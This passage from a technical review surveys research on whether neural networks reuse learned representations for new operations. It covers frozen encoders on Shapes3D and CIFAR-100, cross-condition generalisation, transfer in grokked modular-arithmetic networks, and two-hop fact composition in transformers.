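The layout of the test can explain such low scores. For each of the four rules, the answer is yes for three of the six combinations and no for the other three. When one combination is left out, the readout is trained on two combinations with the same answer as the missing one and three with the opposite answer. If the combinations have equal weight, a readout that learned nothing and always gave the most common answer in training would be wrong every time. One would therefore expect scores like 0.25 and 0.18 if the useless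 labels had spoiled the representation and left the readout with little more than that guess.

The controls rule out that any extra loss would have helped. But the gaps of 0.585 and 0.658 mostly measure the harm done by bad labels, so the gain of 0.17 to 0.19 over source-only training is a better measure of how much the states help. A fairer control would train the encoder on something true about the pictures that the new rules don't need, such as the colour of the floor. This would show whether the gain depends on these particular states or only on having a sensible second task.

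### Photographs and two more architectures

Meng and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In nine pairs of encoders whose accuracy on the original task differed by 0.0036 on average, state-preserving training was ahead by 0.172 on low-shot reuse. When the original task was ordinary classification, source-only training reached an accuracy of 0.754 and state-preserving training reached 0.760, and state-preserving training was ahead by 0.077 on new rules. This time the slightly better classifier was also the better encoder for reuse, but its lead on new rules was more than ten times its lead in classification.

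The classes of CIFAR-100 come in broad groups of five. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how finely an extra training label divided each group, from level 1 (no division) to level 5 (all five classes identified). For each level, they trained separate encoders with five seeds on each of two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. All 50 encoders met the criterion for similar accuracy on the original task.

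| Level | Sizes of the subgroups | Reuse, ResNet-18 | Reuse, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.267 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.300 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.308 | 0.322 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.321 | 0.326 |

Average reuse rises at every step for both networks, and the fitted trend is positive for all ten seeds. The total rise is only 0.054 for ResNet-18 and 0.045 for DenseNet-121. The level 5 encoders also received more information in training, since naming one of five equally likely classes takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per picture and level 1 provides none of these. The experiment therefore shows that more detailed labels make later questions easier at equal accuracy on the original task, but it doesn't show that encoders trained on the same labels differ in this way.

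### How much weight the results can bear

The comparison of the fifteen Shapes3D encoders is the strongest result, because the difference is consistent across all five seeds and is unfavourable to the researchers' own training method. It establishes that equal accuracy on a trained task doesn't guarantee equal reuse.

Five seeds give little support for anything more precise. If the training method made no difference, five paired differences would still all have the same sign one time in sixteen. The bootstrap intervals add less evidence than they seem to, because they come from repeatedly drawing five seeds, with replacement, from the five available. If all five differences are positive, the average of every draw is positive too, so the interval can't include zero. Meng and colleagues note that listing every possible draw, as they did for the two image networks, doesn't guarantee that the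 interval covers the true value 95% of the time.

The choice of states matters more. State-preserving training includes naming the states, so this was in effect a trained operation for only one set of encoders, and the 21 cases all concern rules about those states. That training was likely to help, but it is less obvious that it would help mostly at small budgets. The screening also removed about half of the candidate evaluations in the larger experiment, so the averages apply only to rules that the chosen kind of readout can solve.

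All of these experiments come from one preprint by one group. Comparing the two image networks tests whether the effect depends on the architecture, but both networks use the same dataset and labels.

### Other studies that hold out whole tasks

Other groups have held out whole tasks, though mostly without freezing an encoder and fitting a simple readout. Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, built a recurrent network from components that several tasks can share. The tasks consist of common stages, such as watching a stimulus, remembering it and responding towards or away from it. A separate system infers the current stage and switches on the matching components. The network learned new tasks made of known stages from a few examples. Because its components are shared by design, a network like this would make a good positive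 control for the procedure.

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) reports clear success without such built-in components. Each task has a secret set of k positions in a string of 15 bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. For k = 7 there are 6,435 possible sets. After training on about 122 of these tasks, transformers that wrote out intermediate steps were over 95% accurate on unseen ones. About the same number of training tasks was enough for every k from 3 to 7. Each unseen task is a new sequence of familiar steps, so this is mainly evidence that the network reuses steps.

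Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report much less encouraging results in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained networks to continue sequences, then fine-tuned them on small sets of examples from new tasks. Each new task was a function of a state they thought the network should have learned, such as the board position in Othello. They gave each board a random yes or no and measured how the networks extended the answers to other games. One score measures whether games that reach the same board get the same answer, and the other whether games that reach different boards get different answers. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and 0.624, while an untrained one scored 0.708 and 0.843, so training on the game did not improve the first score and lowered the second.

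This failure may be less serious because the required state need not distinguish every board. The networks were trained to predict the next move, and two different boards can allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat such boards alike, and that a network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. If the trained operation is "which moves are legal next?", the network can merge those boards without losing any information it needs. Many questions about the board are then incompatible operations, and poor results on them don't show that the network lacks shared structure.

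Their experiment on planets is harder to explain away. A transformer predicted the positions of planets with an R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) above 0.9999. After the model was fine-tuned on gravitational forces, its predictions matched a different, nonsensical formula in each of five samples of solar systems, while a model given the true state recovered Newton's law every time. Part of the problem may again be incompatibility. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but the mass of a light planet has almost no effect on its path, so a network can predict the path well without representing the mass. But this can't account for the whole failure, because three of the five formulas leave out the distance to the sun.

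## Whether a distinction is coded consistently and used by the network

When a readout succeeds on a frozen encoder, the representation must contain the distinctions the readout needs. But an ordinary readout can miss two problems. The encoder may code a distinction differently for different inputs, which makes it hard to learn from a few labels, and the network's own answers may not depend on that distinction at all.

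### One vector with two meanings

Suppose an encoder outputs a single component, 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. A faulty connection between the encoder and the readout flips the component for some numbers, and nothing in the readout's input shows which ones. If 8 is flipped and 3 is not, the readout receives a 1 for both. That 1 means "odd" for 3 and "even" for 8, so no readout can classify both correctly. But the encoder hasn't merged 3 and 8, because anyone with a list of the flipped numbers could restore the original values.

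Meng and colleagues call the missing property coordinate consistency. For each input, they consider the set of vectors that could reach the readout. If the connection might flip any number, this set is {0, 1} for both 3 and 8. A single readout can answer correctly for every vector in every set if and only if any two inputs whose sets overlap have the same correct answer. The condition is necessary because a readout can return only one answer for a vector that two inputs share. It is sufficient because the readout can then look up any input that could have produced the vector and return that input's answer.

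Inputs with different answers can overlap for two reasons. Either the encoder gave them the same vector, which loses the distinction, or it gave them different vectors and a later change made them coincide. The second is a failure of coordinate consistency.

If the connection flips every number, the readout only has to swap its two answers. An unrestricted readout can undo any reversible change that is the same for all inputs. A readout that takes a weighted sum can undo only some of these changes, such as a rotation.

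With an ordinary frozen encoder, nothing alters the vectors after encoding, so an unrestricted readout can fail only if the encoder has given different inputs the same vector. A simple readout can still have trouble if the code is inconsistent. For example, if the encoder itself flips the odd–even component for every number above 5 and marks those numbers with a second component, a readout needs both components to tell odd from even, and a weighted sum of the two isn't enough.

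### Scrambling vectors reversibly

Meng and colleagues measured the effect of inconsistent coding by applying reversible transformations to the vectors of encoders they had already trained. In one condition, they applied the same transformation to every sample. In others, each sample received one of two, four or eight transformations, or the transformation varied from sample to sample. The readout received the transformed vectors without information about which transformation applied.

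| Transformations | Low-shot reuse | Loss compared with unchanged vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4096 | |
| One, shared by all samples | 0.4099 | none |
| Two | 0.3449 | 16% |
| Four | 0.2679 | 35% |
| Eight | 0.1836 | 55% |
| One per sample | 0.0154 | 96% |

The scores ranked in the same order for all three training seeds. A likely reason for the steady decline is that the labels are spread over more and more codes. With eight transformations, each code gets about an eighth of the labels, and a single readout has to fit all eight codes. With one transformation per sample, a labelled sample provides almost no information about any other sample.

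Inverting the transformations exactly recovered the original vectors, so reuse necessarily returned to 0.4096 in every condition. This confirms that the transformations destroyed no information, so lost distinctions can't explain the low scores.

The researchers imposed the inconsistency themselves, so their experiment shows how much damage it can do, but not whether trained encoders have it. They also say that the experiment doesn't directly measure the conflicts defined in their theory. Finding inconsistent codes in a trained encoder requires testing its unaltered vectors.

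### Training a readout in one context and testing it in another

Cross-condition generalisation tests whether a distinction is coded consistently across contexts. A researcher fits a readout for the distinction in some contexts and tests it in others. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues developed the method for recordings of brain cells and also applied it to artificial networks in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020).

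Suppose the distinction is between odd and even numbers, and the context is whether a number is small (0 to 5) or large (6 to 11). This gives four conditions, and the table shows four ways an encoder could arrange them. The readout is a weighted sum fitted only to small numbers.

| Arrangement | Small even | Small odd | Large even | Large odd | Accuracy on large numbers | Parallelism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
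| Square | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 100% | 1 |
| Bent square | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, ½) | 100% | 0.89 |
| One component each | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 50% | 0 |
| Flipped | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% | −1 |

In the square, the first component is 1 for odd numbers in both contexts, so the readout also works for large numbers. With one component for each condition, the readout learns weights for the two small conditions only. Both large conditions get the same score, so the readout classifies only one of them correctly. In the flipped arrangement, which is the inconsistent encoder described above, the readout gets every large number wrong.

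A readout trained on labels from all four conditions would reach 100% accuracy on the first three arrangements, so ordinary decoding can't distinguish the square from an encoder with one component for each condition.

The parallelism score measures the geometry directly. It is the cosine of the angle between two difference vectors, each found by subtracting the vector for even from the vector for odd in one context. The score is 1 if the differences point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the square, both differences are (1, 0), so the score is 1. Bernardi and colleagues try every way of pairing the conditions on the two sides of a distinction and report the highest score. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) calculates the score for known binary variables in trained networks by holding all the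 other variables fixed.

The bent square shows that a consistent code doesn't have to be rigid. In the plain square, no weighted sum can separate small even and large odd numbers from the other two conditions. The small third component makes this separation possible, since the weights −1, −1 and 4 give scores of 0, −1, −1 and 0. The odd–even readout still transfers perfectly. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found that many such distortions allow both the separation and the transfer.

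They then trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to output whether each digit was odd and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and readouts fitted to the network's last hidden layer could learn all of them with accuracy close to 1. Only the two trained divisions had cross-condition accuracy significantly above chance, so cross-condition generalisation identified the distinctions that training had required, which ordinary decoding did not.

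The monkey recordings contain a similar case. The animals had learned two sets of rules for the same four pictures, and the rules switched without warning. After a picture appeared, an ordinary readout from one part of the prefrontal cortex decoded which set applied with an accuracy of about 0.9, but cross-condition accuracy was at chance.

The evidence connecting consistent codes to behaviour is weaker. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition accuracy for the current rules fell significantly in all three brain areas, by 0.107, 0.069 and 0.065. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, but these drops were not significant. In the two prefrontal areas (the second and third figures), the two measures fell by similar amounts, and the difference in significance is mostly due to the ordinary measure's larger uncertainty.

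Later studies apply these measures to other systems. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) uses the parallelism score to test whether people and networks code a rule the same way when they combine it with different rules. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies cross-condition generalisation to language models, again with eight conditions and 35 divisions. For each division, a readout learns from three conditions on each side and is tested on the remaining two, giving 16 possible splits. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) treats scores significantly below chance as a separate result, because they indicate that the code is flipped rather than missing.

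### Why training on several operations produces consistent codes

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, investigated where consistent codes come from. They scrambled five hidden variables, comparable to the colour and shape of a berry, into an input with close to 200 dimensions. With this input, readouts trained on one half of a variable's range did much worse on the other half.

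The researchers then trained networks on different numbers of yes/no operations, each of which divided the space of hidden variables with a randomly placed flat boundary. For each network, they fitted a readout for a new division on one half of the space and tested it on the other half. The readout did badly when the network had been trained on one or two operations, but its accuracy exceeded 90% when the network had been trained on eight.

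Johnston and Fusi explain this by counting dimensions. The output layer can fit all the operations most easily if the representation is a weighted combination of their answers. These answers all depend on the same five variables, so they are correlated and vary in roughly as many dimensions as there are variables or operations, whichever is smaller. Training on ten operations therefore strengthens a component with about five dimensions, which comes to dominate the representation.

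The explanation also predicts when consistent codes should not appear. The researchers created random operations by dividing the space into cells and assigning each cell a yes or no at random. These operations have little in common, and networks trained only on them did not develop a consistent code for the hidden variables. But networks trained on 15 operations with flat boundaries kept a strongly consistent code even when they also learned more than 45 random ones.

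A consistent code does not prove that operations share a representation. The two encoders for the remainders modulo 2 and 3 show why. One has a component for each of the six places, and the other has separate rules side by side. Suppose a readout for odd or even is fitted to numbers whose remainder modulo 3 is 0 or 1, then tested on those whose remainder is 2. With separate rules, the readout is always right, because the odd and even components apply to every number. With the six-place encoder, it does no better than guessing, because the fitting gave it no information about places 2 and 5. Yet the six-place encoder did better on whether a number is at most one step from a multiple of six. Cross-condition generalisation tests whether one distinction has the same code in every context, while a held-out operation can test whether the encoder makes combinations of distinctions available.

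### Removing and swapping parts

An encoder might contain both the six-place code and the separate rules, with heads that take their answers only from the rules. A readout would then find the six places, even though the trained operations don't depend on them. To test whether the operations use a supposed shared part, a researcher has to change that part and see whether the answers change.

One way to test whether the network uses part of a representation is to swap that part between inputs. For example, we can record the part's values when the network runs on 7, then run the network on 8 with only that part replaced by the recorded values. The number 7 has remainder 1 modulo both 2 and 3, while 8 has remainder 0 modulo 2 and 2 modulo 3.

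| Answers for 8 after the swap (modulo 2, modulo 3) | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Both operations use the part |
| 1 and 2, or 0 and 1 | Only one operation uses it |
| 0 and 2 | Neither uses it, or the network has another copy |
| 0 and 0, or 1 and 0 | The swap has disrupted the network |

Replacing the whole vector would be uninformative, because the heads receive nothing else and any encoder would then give the answers for 7. One successful swap is weak evidence, since random answers would match the prediction one time in six. Other pairs allow more specific predictions. For example, 2 and 5 have the same remainder modulo 3, so swapping them should change only the answer modulo 2.

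Even if every prediction holds, the part may contain two separate rules, so the researcher has to repeat the swaps with smaller pieces. If one piece controls only the remainder modulo 2 and another only the remainder modulo 3, the rules are separate.

Removal replaces the part with something uninformative, such as its average value. Here too, the researcher should predict which answers will change. Suppose the removal leaves the network unable to distinguish places three steps apart (0 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 5). If nothing else in the network makes up for the loss, accuracy on the remainder modulo 2 should fall to 50%. Accuracy on the remainder modulo 3 should stay at 100%, because the confused places have the same remainder modulo 3.

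If a removal damages several operations at once, it has disturbed something they all depend on, but this need not be a shared intermediate result. The separate rules for the remainders modulo 2 and 3 both use the last binary digit. Removing the weights that read this digit would damage both operations even though neither uses anything the other computes. Removal can also produce vectors unlike any the later layers received in training, and the heads may fail for that reason alone.

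Two controls help rule out these explanations. The first removes a random part of the vectors that changes them by about as much as removing the distinction does. The second removes the distinction and tests an operation that uses the same inputs but doesn't need it. If the answers stay correct in both controls, and the errors caused by removing the distinction match the predicted confusions, sharing is a much better explanation than general damage.

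If a network can still perform an operation after part of it is removed, the operation didn't need that part under those conditions. Csordás and colleagues used this reasoning to tell that their networks had learned addition twice. But the network may have used the part before it was removed, then switched to another copy of the operation.

Patterns of activity can suggest which parts of a network to remove. Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained individual networks to perform 20 tasks each and found that their units formed clusters. A cluster that is active in several tasks may be a shared part, but only an intervention can show that those tasks depend on it.

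### True labels inside networks trained on false ones

A network's inner layers can also contain information that its answers don't reflect. For example, a readout from one layer of the network trained on mostly mislabelled digits got far more test digits right than the network did. Ketha and Ramaswamy found a similar gap in a network trained on pictures of clothing with the same proportion of wrong labels, where a readout from one layer reached about 75% accuracy and the network 25%. For each class, their readout finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation among the vectors with that label. It then assigns a new vector to the class whose directions make the smallest angle with it.

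This is possible because the false labels leave a signal. The researchers replaced each label with probability 0.8, drawing the new one at random from all ten classes, including the original. A picture therefore keeps its true label with probability 0.28 and gets any particular false label with probability 0.08. The true label remains the most common one for each kind of picture, and a readout that summarises whole classes can detect this. If the researchers replace every label, all ten are equally likely and no signal remains. At lower replacement rates, the best readout beat the network in every case but one.

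Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the layer with the highest test accuracy, which favours the readout. This could explain some of the smallest gains, but not a rise from 25% to about 75%.

The clearest evidence comes from the networks' training pictures. When about 36% of the labels were false, a readout from a middle layer of the digit network gave the true class for over 90% of these pictures. It must therefore have been right about roughly 70% or more of the mislabelled ones, although training had pushed the network to output their false labels. So a network can memorise outputs and still have reusable structure in its inner layers.

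In later work, Ketha and Ramaswamy followed this structure through training. At first, the readout's accuracy mostly rose with the network's test accuracy. Both peaked early, then the network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the readout's usually dropped less. This suggests that the networks learned general distinctions first and that later memorisation damaged the outputs more than the representation.

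The researchers also fitted a linear readout to the last hidden layer and used it to set the weights of the network's output layer. In many cases, this improved test accuracy without further training. The edit left the hidden layers unchanged, so in those cases at least part of the error came from the output weights. The improvement doesn't show that the original network used the true classes to produce its answers. Showing that would require removing or swapping the class information.

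Results from networks trained on entirely random labels are harder to interpret. Readouts fitted with the true labels reached 95% accuracy on digits and 69% on clothing, but only 4% on a collection with 100 classes, where guessing gets 1%. The true classes were in effect a new operation for these networks, because their training labels had nothing to do with the pictures. But the readouts were fitted with the true label of every training picture, so much of their accuracy could have come from that fitting rather than from what the networks had learned.

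Features from random weights may also have helped. In ResNet-18, readouts from some early layers were more accurate before training than the network itself ever became when many labels were wrong. The 95% on digits may therefore depend little on what the network learned.

Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried the reverse, taking networks trained on true labels and fitting readouts to false ones. In some cases, these readouts reproduced a large share of the false labels. A readout's success in reproducing memorised answers is therefore not evidence that the network had memorised them, so tests with arbitrary labels are a necessary control.

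## What trained networks carry over to new operations

Modular arithmetic is well suited to studying reuse because the structure that two operations could share can be worked out in advance. Networks that have grokked addition modulo a prime p tend to place the numbers on circles. They represent each number a by cos wa and sin wa, the coordinates of the point at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. For k = 1, the numbers run round the circle in order, like the hours on a clock, and for k = 2 each step covers twice the angle. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, derived exact weights that make a two-layer network add in this way, and found that ordinary training produces nearly the same weights.

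### One circle for addition and subtraction

A network can compute the position of a + b from the positions of a and b, because

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.

The position of a − b needs the same products with one sign changed:

cos w(a − b) = cos wa · cos wb + sin wa · sin wb.

The sines work the same way. Adding sin wa · cos wb and cos wa · sin wb gives sin w(a + b), and subtracting the second from the first gives sin w(a − b). Four products are therefore enough for both operations.

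The head turns the position into an answer by giving each candidate c the score cos w(a + b − c). This equals cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc, a weighted sum whose weights depend only on c. The right candidate scores 1. On the circle with k = 1, its neighbours score almost as high, at cos(2π/97) or about 0.998, so networks add the scores from several circles with different k.

A readout that receives the four products of cos wa and sin wa with cos wb and sin wb can learn subtraction as a weighted sum. A readout that receives only cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) can't, because pairs with the same sum give it the same input. For example, it can't distinguish 8 and 3 from 9 and 2, although their differences are 5 and 7. How much of addition carries over to subtraction therefore depends on which layer the researcher uses as the readout's input.

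Cutting Gromov's network at the hidden layer keeps what subtraction needs. Each hidden unit adds a wave for a and a wave for b, then squares the total:

(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))².

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts. Multiplying out the square gives a wave in a + b with shift φ₁ + φ₂ and a wave in a − b with shift φ₁ − φ₂, along with terms that depend on a alone, on b alone or on neither. The output weights are waves with shift φ₃. If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ in every unit, the waves in a + b reinforce one another and the other terms, whose shifts are random, cancel, so the network computes addition. New output weights with φ₃ = φ₁ − φ₂ would reinforce the waves in a − b instead. In this idealised network, subtraction therefore needs only a new linear readout on the frozen hidden layer.

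Trained networks match the ideal weights only approximately, so they need a separate test. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) froze encoders trained on addition modulo 113 and fitted a linear readout for subtraction. Late in training, the encoders that had grokked addition supported more accurate subtraction on held-out pairs than those that had not. Among the grokked encoders, a plain feedforward network did much better than a transformer, but the paper does not establish why. Grokked encoders also did better when they were trained to compose two permutations of five objects and the new operation was composing one permutation with the inverse of another.

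This is the most direct arithmetic test of a held-out operation, but it is lenient. The readout had labels for 60% of the 6,328 pairs, which is far from low-shot. In every pair, a was also larger than b, so each unordered pair occurred only once, and an encoder could represent (8, 3) and (3, 8) identically without losing information the test required.

### A different circle for multiplication

The circle for addition modulo 7 has a separate place for each of the seven numbers, so a readout with a large enough table could look up any a × b. But a weighted sum of the four coordinate products can't even determine whether a × b equals 1 modulo 7. Such a sum always splits into a part that depends on a + b and a part that depends on a − b, even if it includes circles with every possible k. Four pairs (a, b) are enough to show that no sum of this form can make the distinction.

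| Pair | Sum modulo 7 | Difference modulo 7 | Product modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The first two pairs have sums 2 and 6 and differences 0 and 5, and so do the last two. The scores of the first two pairs must therefore add up to the same total as those of the last two, which rules out a correct readout, as it did for the binary digits of 0, 6, 2 and 4.

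Multiplication becomes easy if the numbers are put in a different order. The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. Every number except 0 is therefore a power of 3, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm to base 3 | 0 or 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying numbers modulo 7 means adding their logarithms modulo 6. For example, 2 and 4 have logarithms 2 and 4, which add up to 6. The number with logarithm 6 is 1, and 2 × 4 = 8 is 1 modulo 7. A network can therefore multiply with the same trigonometric identities if it uses a circle with six places in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Zero has no logarithm and needs separate treatment.

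Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found this arrangement in trained networks. For each operation modulo 61, they computed a table showing which combinations of inputs the network relied on. The tables for addition and subtraction had clear diagonal stripes. The tables for multiplication and division had no obvious pattern until the researchers ordered the rows and columns by their logarithms, which revealed the same stripes. They also found the stripes with kernel machines, a different kind of learning method, so the pattern seems to come from the operation more than from the architecture.

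### Which frozen parts help with which operations

If addition and multiplication differ mainly in where the numbers sit on the circle, a network trained on one should contain a part that helps with the other and a part that doesn't. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) ran a suitable experiment in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, using a one-layer transformer and modulus 97. They trained it on one operation until it grokked, copied part of it into a new network, froze that part and trained the rest on a second operation. The copied part was either the embedding, which turns each number into a vector, or the body, everything between the embedding and the output layer. They normally trained on 30% of the 9,409 pairs for at most 300,000 steps.

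The results with frozen embeddings fit the picture of two circles. Embeddings from addition sped up learning of subtraction, and vice versa. Embeddings from either operation hindered learning of multiplication, and embeddings from multiplication hindered learning of both. In some combinations, the embeddings hindered learning even when 90% of the pairs were in the training set.

With a frozen random embedding, by contrast, networks grokked all three operations. An embedding made for the wrong operation can thus be worse than an untrained one. Furuta and colleagues found that addition embeddings contain only a few frequencies, while multiplication embeddings use all of them about equally. The multiplication pattern follows from a classical result in number theory that the sine and cosine of the angle for a number's logarithm together contain every nonzero frequency of the number itself in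 equal strength. A random embedding also has all these frequencies, which may be why it is more useful to the network than an addition embedding.

The poor transfer to multiplication is probably not because multiplication is harder to learn. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that transformers grokked multiplication modulo 97 after 35,200 steps on average and addition after 50,800, although individual runs varied a lot.

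The frozen bodies, by contrast, helped when there were few training pairs, with a body from addition speeding up multiplication and a body from multiplication speeding up addition. This may be because the trigonometric identities hold for any angles, so the part of the network that combines sines and cosines need not depend on how many positions the circle has or which number is at each one. A new embedding could give each number the angle of its logarithm, the old body could add the angles, and a new output layer could turn the result back into a number. Furuta and colleagues say only that the two operations may both exploit symmetry.

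No frozen body worked for subtraction, and bodies from subtraction helped with none of the three operations. Symmetry may explain part of this. If a body from addition treats (3, 8) and (8, 3) alike, no new embedding can restore their order. But subtraction failed even with a body from a network that had learned subtraction. Training must sometimes fail to find an embedding that suits a frozen body even when one exists, so a failure in these experiments is weaker evidence than a success.

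Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, predicted which bodies should transfer. In their account, addition and multiplication both add the two numbers' codes, while subtraction and division both subtract one code from the other. They tested this with a larger transformer and 5,000 training pairs (53% of the total).

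| Frozen body from | New operation | Steps from scratch | Steps with the frozen body |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | x·y | 20,367 | 3,939 |
| x·y | x + y | 11,647 | 1,087 |
| x − y | x/y | 35,543 | 4,115 |
| x/y | x − y | 38,879 | 2,115 |
| x + y | (x + y)² | 28,459 | 2,635 |

The standard deviations are often nearly as large as the averages, but the frozen body was at least five times as fast in every row. The success with subtraction and division doesn't contradict Furuta and colleagues, who left division out.

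Frozen bodies are evidence for a shared procedure rather than shared distinctions, because the network relearns the representation of each number in a new embedding and only the method of combining two numbers carries over. Frozen embeddings come closer to reuse as defined here. Park and colleagues trained networks to add three numbers modulo 97 from 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible triples. Networks trained from scratch reached 32% accuracy and never grokked within 100,000 steps, while those given a frozen embedding from two-number addition grokked after about 29,500 steps. Everything after the embedding was still trainable, so a simple readout might not have been enough.

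Transfer becomes less reliable when the new operation is more complicated. The table shows the smallest share of the pairs with which Furuta and colleagues' networks grokked each operation. "Never" means that the networks didn't grok the operation at any share the researchers tried.

| New operation | From scratch | Addition embedding | Addition body | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication body |
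|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a − b | 40% | 30% | 30% | never | 30% |
| 2a + 3b | 40% | 30% | 30% | never | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | never | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| a² − b² | 30% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | 90% | never | 70% | never |
| a³ + ab | 90% | never | never | never | never |

For 2a − b and 2a + 3b, the addition embedding lowers the number of labels needed and the multiplication embedding prevents grokking. This is expected from the two circles, since both operations only add and subtract multiples of the inputs. For a² − b², every frozen part makes results worse, presumably because a network trained from scratch can adapt all its weights. Even 30% of the pairs is about 2,800 labelled examples, so these results are evidence of training that is faster or needs fewer labels, not of low-shot reuse.

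### Three operations in one encoder

Training several operations together might encourage a network to share more structure between them. In theory, the encoder in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* could treat all three of its operations as addition, by adding the numbers themselves for x + y, their logarithms for x·y and their squares for x² + y². Gromov's exact weights for x² + y² are the weights for addition with each number replaced by its square in the first layer and the output layer unchanged.

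The measurements show that the networks used mostly separate mechanisms for different operations. For each operation, the study found the ten directions in weight space that most affected its loss and removed them from the trained weights. Removing the directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points, while accuracy on the other two operations stayed within 1% of its earlier level. Removing the directions for both addition and multiplication barely affected x² + y², although the network could have computed it from x + y and x·y. The average overlap between the directions for different operations was only 0.06 to 0.12. The pattern held across three network sizes and five strengths of weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero.

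This doesn't rule out a shared part. Addition kept most of its accuracy after the removal, so the ten directions can't contain everything it depends on. The study's selectivity index doesn't show this, because it measures the damage to one operation relative to the damage to the others, not how large the damage is. The index is 0.98 if accuracy falls by 10 points for addition and 0.1 for the others, and also if it falls by 100 points for addition and 1 for the others.

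The study also found that removing any one of the first three main directions in which the weights moved during training ruined all three operations. But the first direction alone accounts for 90% to 97% of the variation in the weights over training, so removing it takes the network far from its trained state. The resulting failure may reflect general damage rather than the loss of a shared intermediate result.

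The network's design also makes separate machinery less surprising. The three heads receive the same vector at the same time, so the encoder must finish all three calculations in one pass. A single adder would have to run on the numbers, their logarithms and their squares in parallel, and parallel copies within one layer need their own neurons. Duplication may be the easiest solution even when the operations have the same form, as with the networks of Csordás and colleagues that learned addition twice.

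Joint training didn't make learning faster either. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), a network trained on three operations together took 17,900 steps to grok addition, 24,800 for multiplication and 30,500 for x² + y². Similar networks trained on only one of these operations grokked it within 5,000 steps. Furuta and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on 30% of the pairs didn't grok a mixture of addition, subtraction and multiplication, although they did grok each operation on its own.

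Training on some mixtures of operations does help networks generalise. Furuta and colleagues trained networks on a² + b², (a + b)² and a² + ab + b² together. These networks generalised on the third operation with 30% of the pairs, whereas networks trained on it alone needed 80%. The third operation is half the sum of the other two, so a network that has learned those could reuse their results, though the experiment doesn't show that it does.

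These joint experiments don't test a held-out operation, because training covered every operation. One could test transfer to a new operation by freezing the three-operation encoder and fitting a new head, with few labels, to an operation such as x² + xy + y². Swapping x and y doesn't change the answer, so the state the encoder must represent is enough to determine it. None of the three trained operations gives the answer on its own. Repeating the test with an encoder trained only on addition would show whether the other two operations had contributed anything.

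### Facts that only one part of the network can use

In arithmetic, the main obstacle to reuse was the form of the representation. In experiments with facts, another obstacle was where the network stored the information. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, chosen from 200 kinds, which gives 40,000 single facts. The network also learned to answer two-step questions without writing down the intermediate step. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should answer when Barack's wife was born without first writing "Michelle".

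The training set contained every fact, but 2,000 of them, the reserved facts, never appeared in a two-step question. This allowed one test with new two-step questions about the other 38,000 facts and another with two-step questions about the reserved facts. The second test applied a trained operation to inputs it had not been paired with in training.

After about 14,000 steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but at most 9.2% of new questions about ordinary facts, which it had seen in combinations during training. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of these new questions correctly. Even after 2 million steps, it had not learned to answer questions about the reserved facts, which it had never seen in combinations. The network would therefore pass the usual test on held-out examples, even though it had learned to combine only facts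 that it had already seen in combinations.

To find out why, the researchers swapped inner vectors between slightly different questions and counted how often the answer changed. They also decoded the inner vectors with the network's own output layer. Together, these methods give the following account of a grokked network:

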